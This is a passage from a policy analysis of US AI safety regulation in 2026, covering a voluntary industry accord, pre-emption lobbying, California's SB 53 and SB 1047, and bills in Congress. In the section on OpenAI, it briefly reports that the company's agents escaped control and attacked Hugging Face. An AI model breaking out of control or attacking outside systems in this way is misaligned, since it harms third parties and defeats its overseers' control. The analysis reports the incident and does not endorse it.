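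The timing also counts against the accord as the main cause. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were disagreeing by 10 September about how far a bill should go. Five days later, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published at 4:43 a.m. on the day of the accord, before the executives met for lunch, quoted Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, as saying that there would be no committee action before the election.

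The best evidence that voluntary measures delay law is what House Speaker Mike Johnson said outside the White House that afternoon. He promised no legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles," with its layers of internal and external review. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Both men could have opposed a statute without the accord, but it gave them an alternative to offer, which could still influence an undecided legislator next year.

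Whether such an influence would be harmful depends on how much the accord achieves. Suppose developers take 20% of the important precautions with neither an accord nor a statute, and 60% with a statute alone. If the accord alone raises the figure to 50%, even an accord that stopped a bill would do harm only if the bill had more than a 75% chance of passing. No AI safety bill had close to that chance in September. But if the accord raises the figure only to 25%, the threshold falls to 12.5%, so the accord could do harm by stopping a bill that was unlikely to pass.

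The accord may also prepare for law, since its text, according to Roll Call, allows that the steps it lists could eventually become binding rules. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, described a similar sequence to reporters that day, in which the industry would work out rules it could operate within and perhaps some form of certification. Neither version includes a date, so the preparation could continue indefinitely without a law.

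### Lobbying over state laws

Companies have more direct ways to influence legislation than making promises. One is to seek federal pre-emption, in which Congress bars states from regulating something. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The following month, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favours a single national policy over separate state ones, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

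AI companies are divided on this. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. That same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so it was funding a campaign for industry-wide rules while loosening its own. This is consistent with its argument that one company cannot hold back alone, although a donation also costs much less than a pause.

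This spending makes the delay theory harder to test, because when a bill fails after companies have both made pledges and funded campaigns, researchers cannot easily tell which mattered. In New York, the available evidence suggests that the RAISE Act was weakened because industry put months of pressure on the governor's negotiations, not because the companies' pledges reassured officials.

Several federal proposals have also tied federal rules to pre-emption of state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would for three years have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The draft would also have created federal requirements for frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*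 compares with the state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version as the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power for the government. Supporters wanted uniform rules, and in a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters said he preferred clear national standards to fifty separate sets.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a similar exchange. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care backed by a power to block releases would be much stronger than anything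 in SB 53, so pre-emption would weaken the law only if Congress replaced the state rules with weaker ones or with nothing.

### From a company's promise to a legal duty

The history of one promise, to protect unreleased model weights, shows how preparation can work.

| Text | What it asks of a developer | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights | None |
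| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework describing how it secures "unreleased model weights" against tampering and theft | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | State which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop, and put matching protections in place | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act's security duty, since August 2026 |

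California's SB 53 keeps the subject of the 2023 promise and almost its wording. A developer could satisfy the promise to "invest" by spending almost any amount, but SB 53 requires it to write down its practices and follow them. The EU's code goes further by having a company name its likely attackers, so an inspector can test its defences against them.

In the study of the White House promises, companies had also published the least about this security commitment. SB 53 therefore did the most in an area where the norm had been least effective. This supports the idea that law and norms complement each other, although SB 53 still lets each company decide how much security is enough.

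Legislators have written only some of the companies' voluntary commitments into law. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. No state has made that a legal duty, though legislatures in California and New York tried. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required safeguards and outside audits, created a state board to oversee frontier models, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the weaker SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it.

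These two cases fit the pattern in the experiments, since the parts of the promises that companies found easy to accept became law and the hardest part did not. But they are weak evidence that the promises caused this outcome. Newsom's main published objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In the same message, he said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

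SB 1047 also complicates the theory that voluntary measures prepare for law. Its sponsor introduced it in February 2024, when only a few developers had published a safety framework, so legislators evidently did not need an industry norm to draft a law. The norm seems to have made it easier to pass laws requiring what leading developers already claimed to do, since few of them could call such laws unworkable.

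Norms among staff can also lead to legislation. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that the bill "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI employees. This is the clearest link between a norm and a federal bill, because the bill's own backers describe it. However, the bill covers only monitoring, and the employees had asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development.

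### OpenAI's changes of mind

OpenAI has taken several positions on regulation. In 2023 it openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, it urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it called on California to strengthen SB 53.

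OpenAI may have made the request because it learned from the breach. Its disclosure had shown how little the law required after a serious escape, and having just been through one, the company was better placed to say what a report should contain. Another explanation is that stricter rules had become likely anyway, so OpenAI was better off helping to write them. It also had less to lose from a demanding reporting rule once it had published its failures, and such a rule would oblige its rivals to publish theirs. The request would have been better evidence of a lasting change if it had come before the breach. OpenAI's June blueprint would base a single national standard on the state laws, so a stronger SB 53 would at least strengthen that standard.

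The episode partly supports the Carnegie Endowment's argument that disclosure laws produce the evidence for better ones. Legislators did use the breach as evidence. In a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan that week, Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the information came from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, while the reporting rule in California's SB 53 produced no public account of the breach. The FRONTIER Act also predated the breach, since its sponsors had published their first draft in June. The bill's summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as SB 53, so the bill's drafters drew at least as much on that law as on the breach.

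### Congress after the November elections

AI bills have become stronger since the September accord, which suggests that the accord did not satisfy legislators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

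| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
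| Republican support | One sponsor | None | None formally; Trahan is still talking to Obernolte |

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, and would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. These provisions would address harm to outsiders and the difficulty of slowing down alone, two problems that voluntary measures have handled badly. The Act's main weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

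The accord may have had little to do with this shift. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the companies' escapes and hacking incidents had made AI safety more urgent for both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing of frontier models on the day of the accord, two weeks after he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Introducing a bill also takes very little effort. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to start again. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.

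One reasonable argument for leaving the accord voluntary for now is that nobody yet knows what a competent audit of a frontier developer involves. The six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December. If legislators wait a year or two, they could copy whatever has worked, whereas a law passed this winter could lock in a poor method. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubts that companies heading for enormous share offerings will use the time well. He asked on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted them to regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of those offerings instead.

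Congress can also pass a law before every detail is settled, which weakens the argument for waiting. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months would give the regulator time to study the first audits before writing its standards, though that would be too long in an emergency that the Act's halting orders didn't cover. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to keep trying. A signatory that sincerely plans to hire an auditor would lose little from a law that required one, and it would know that its rivals had to do the same. If the six companies lobby against such a requirement next year, it will be much harder to believe that they meant the accord as preparation for law.
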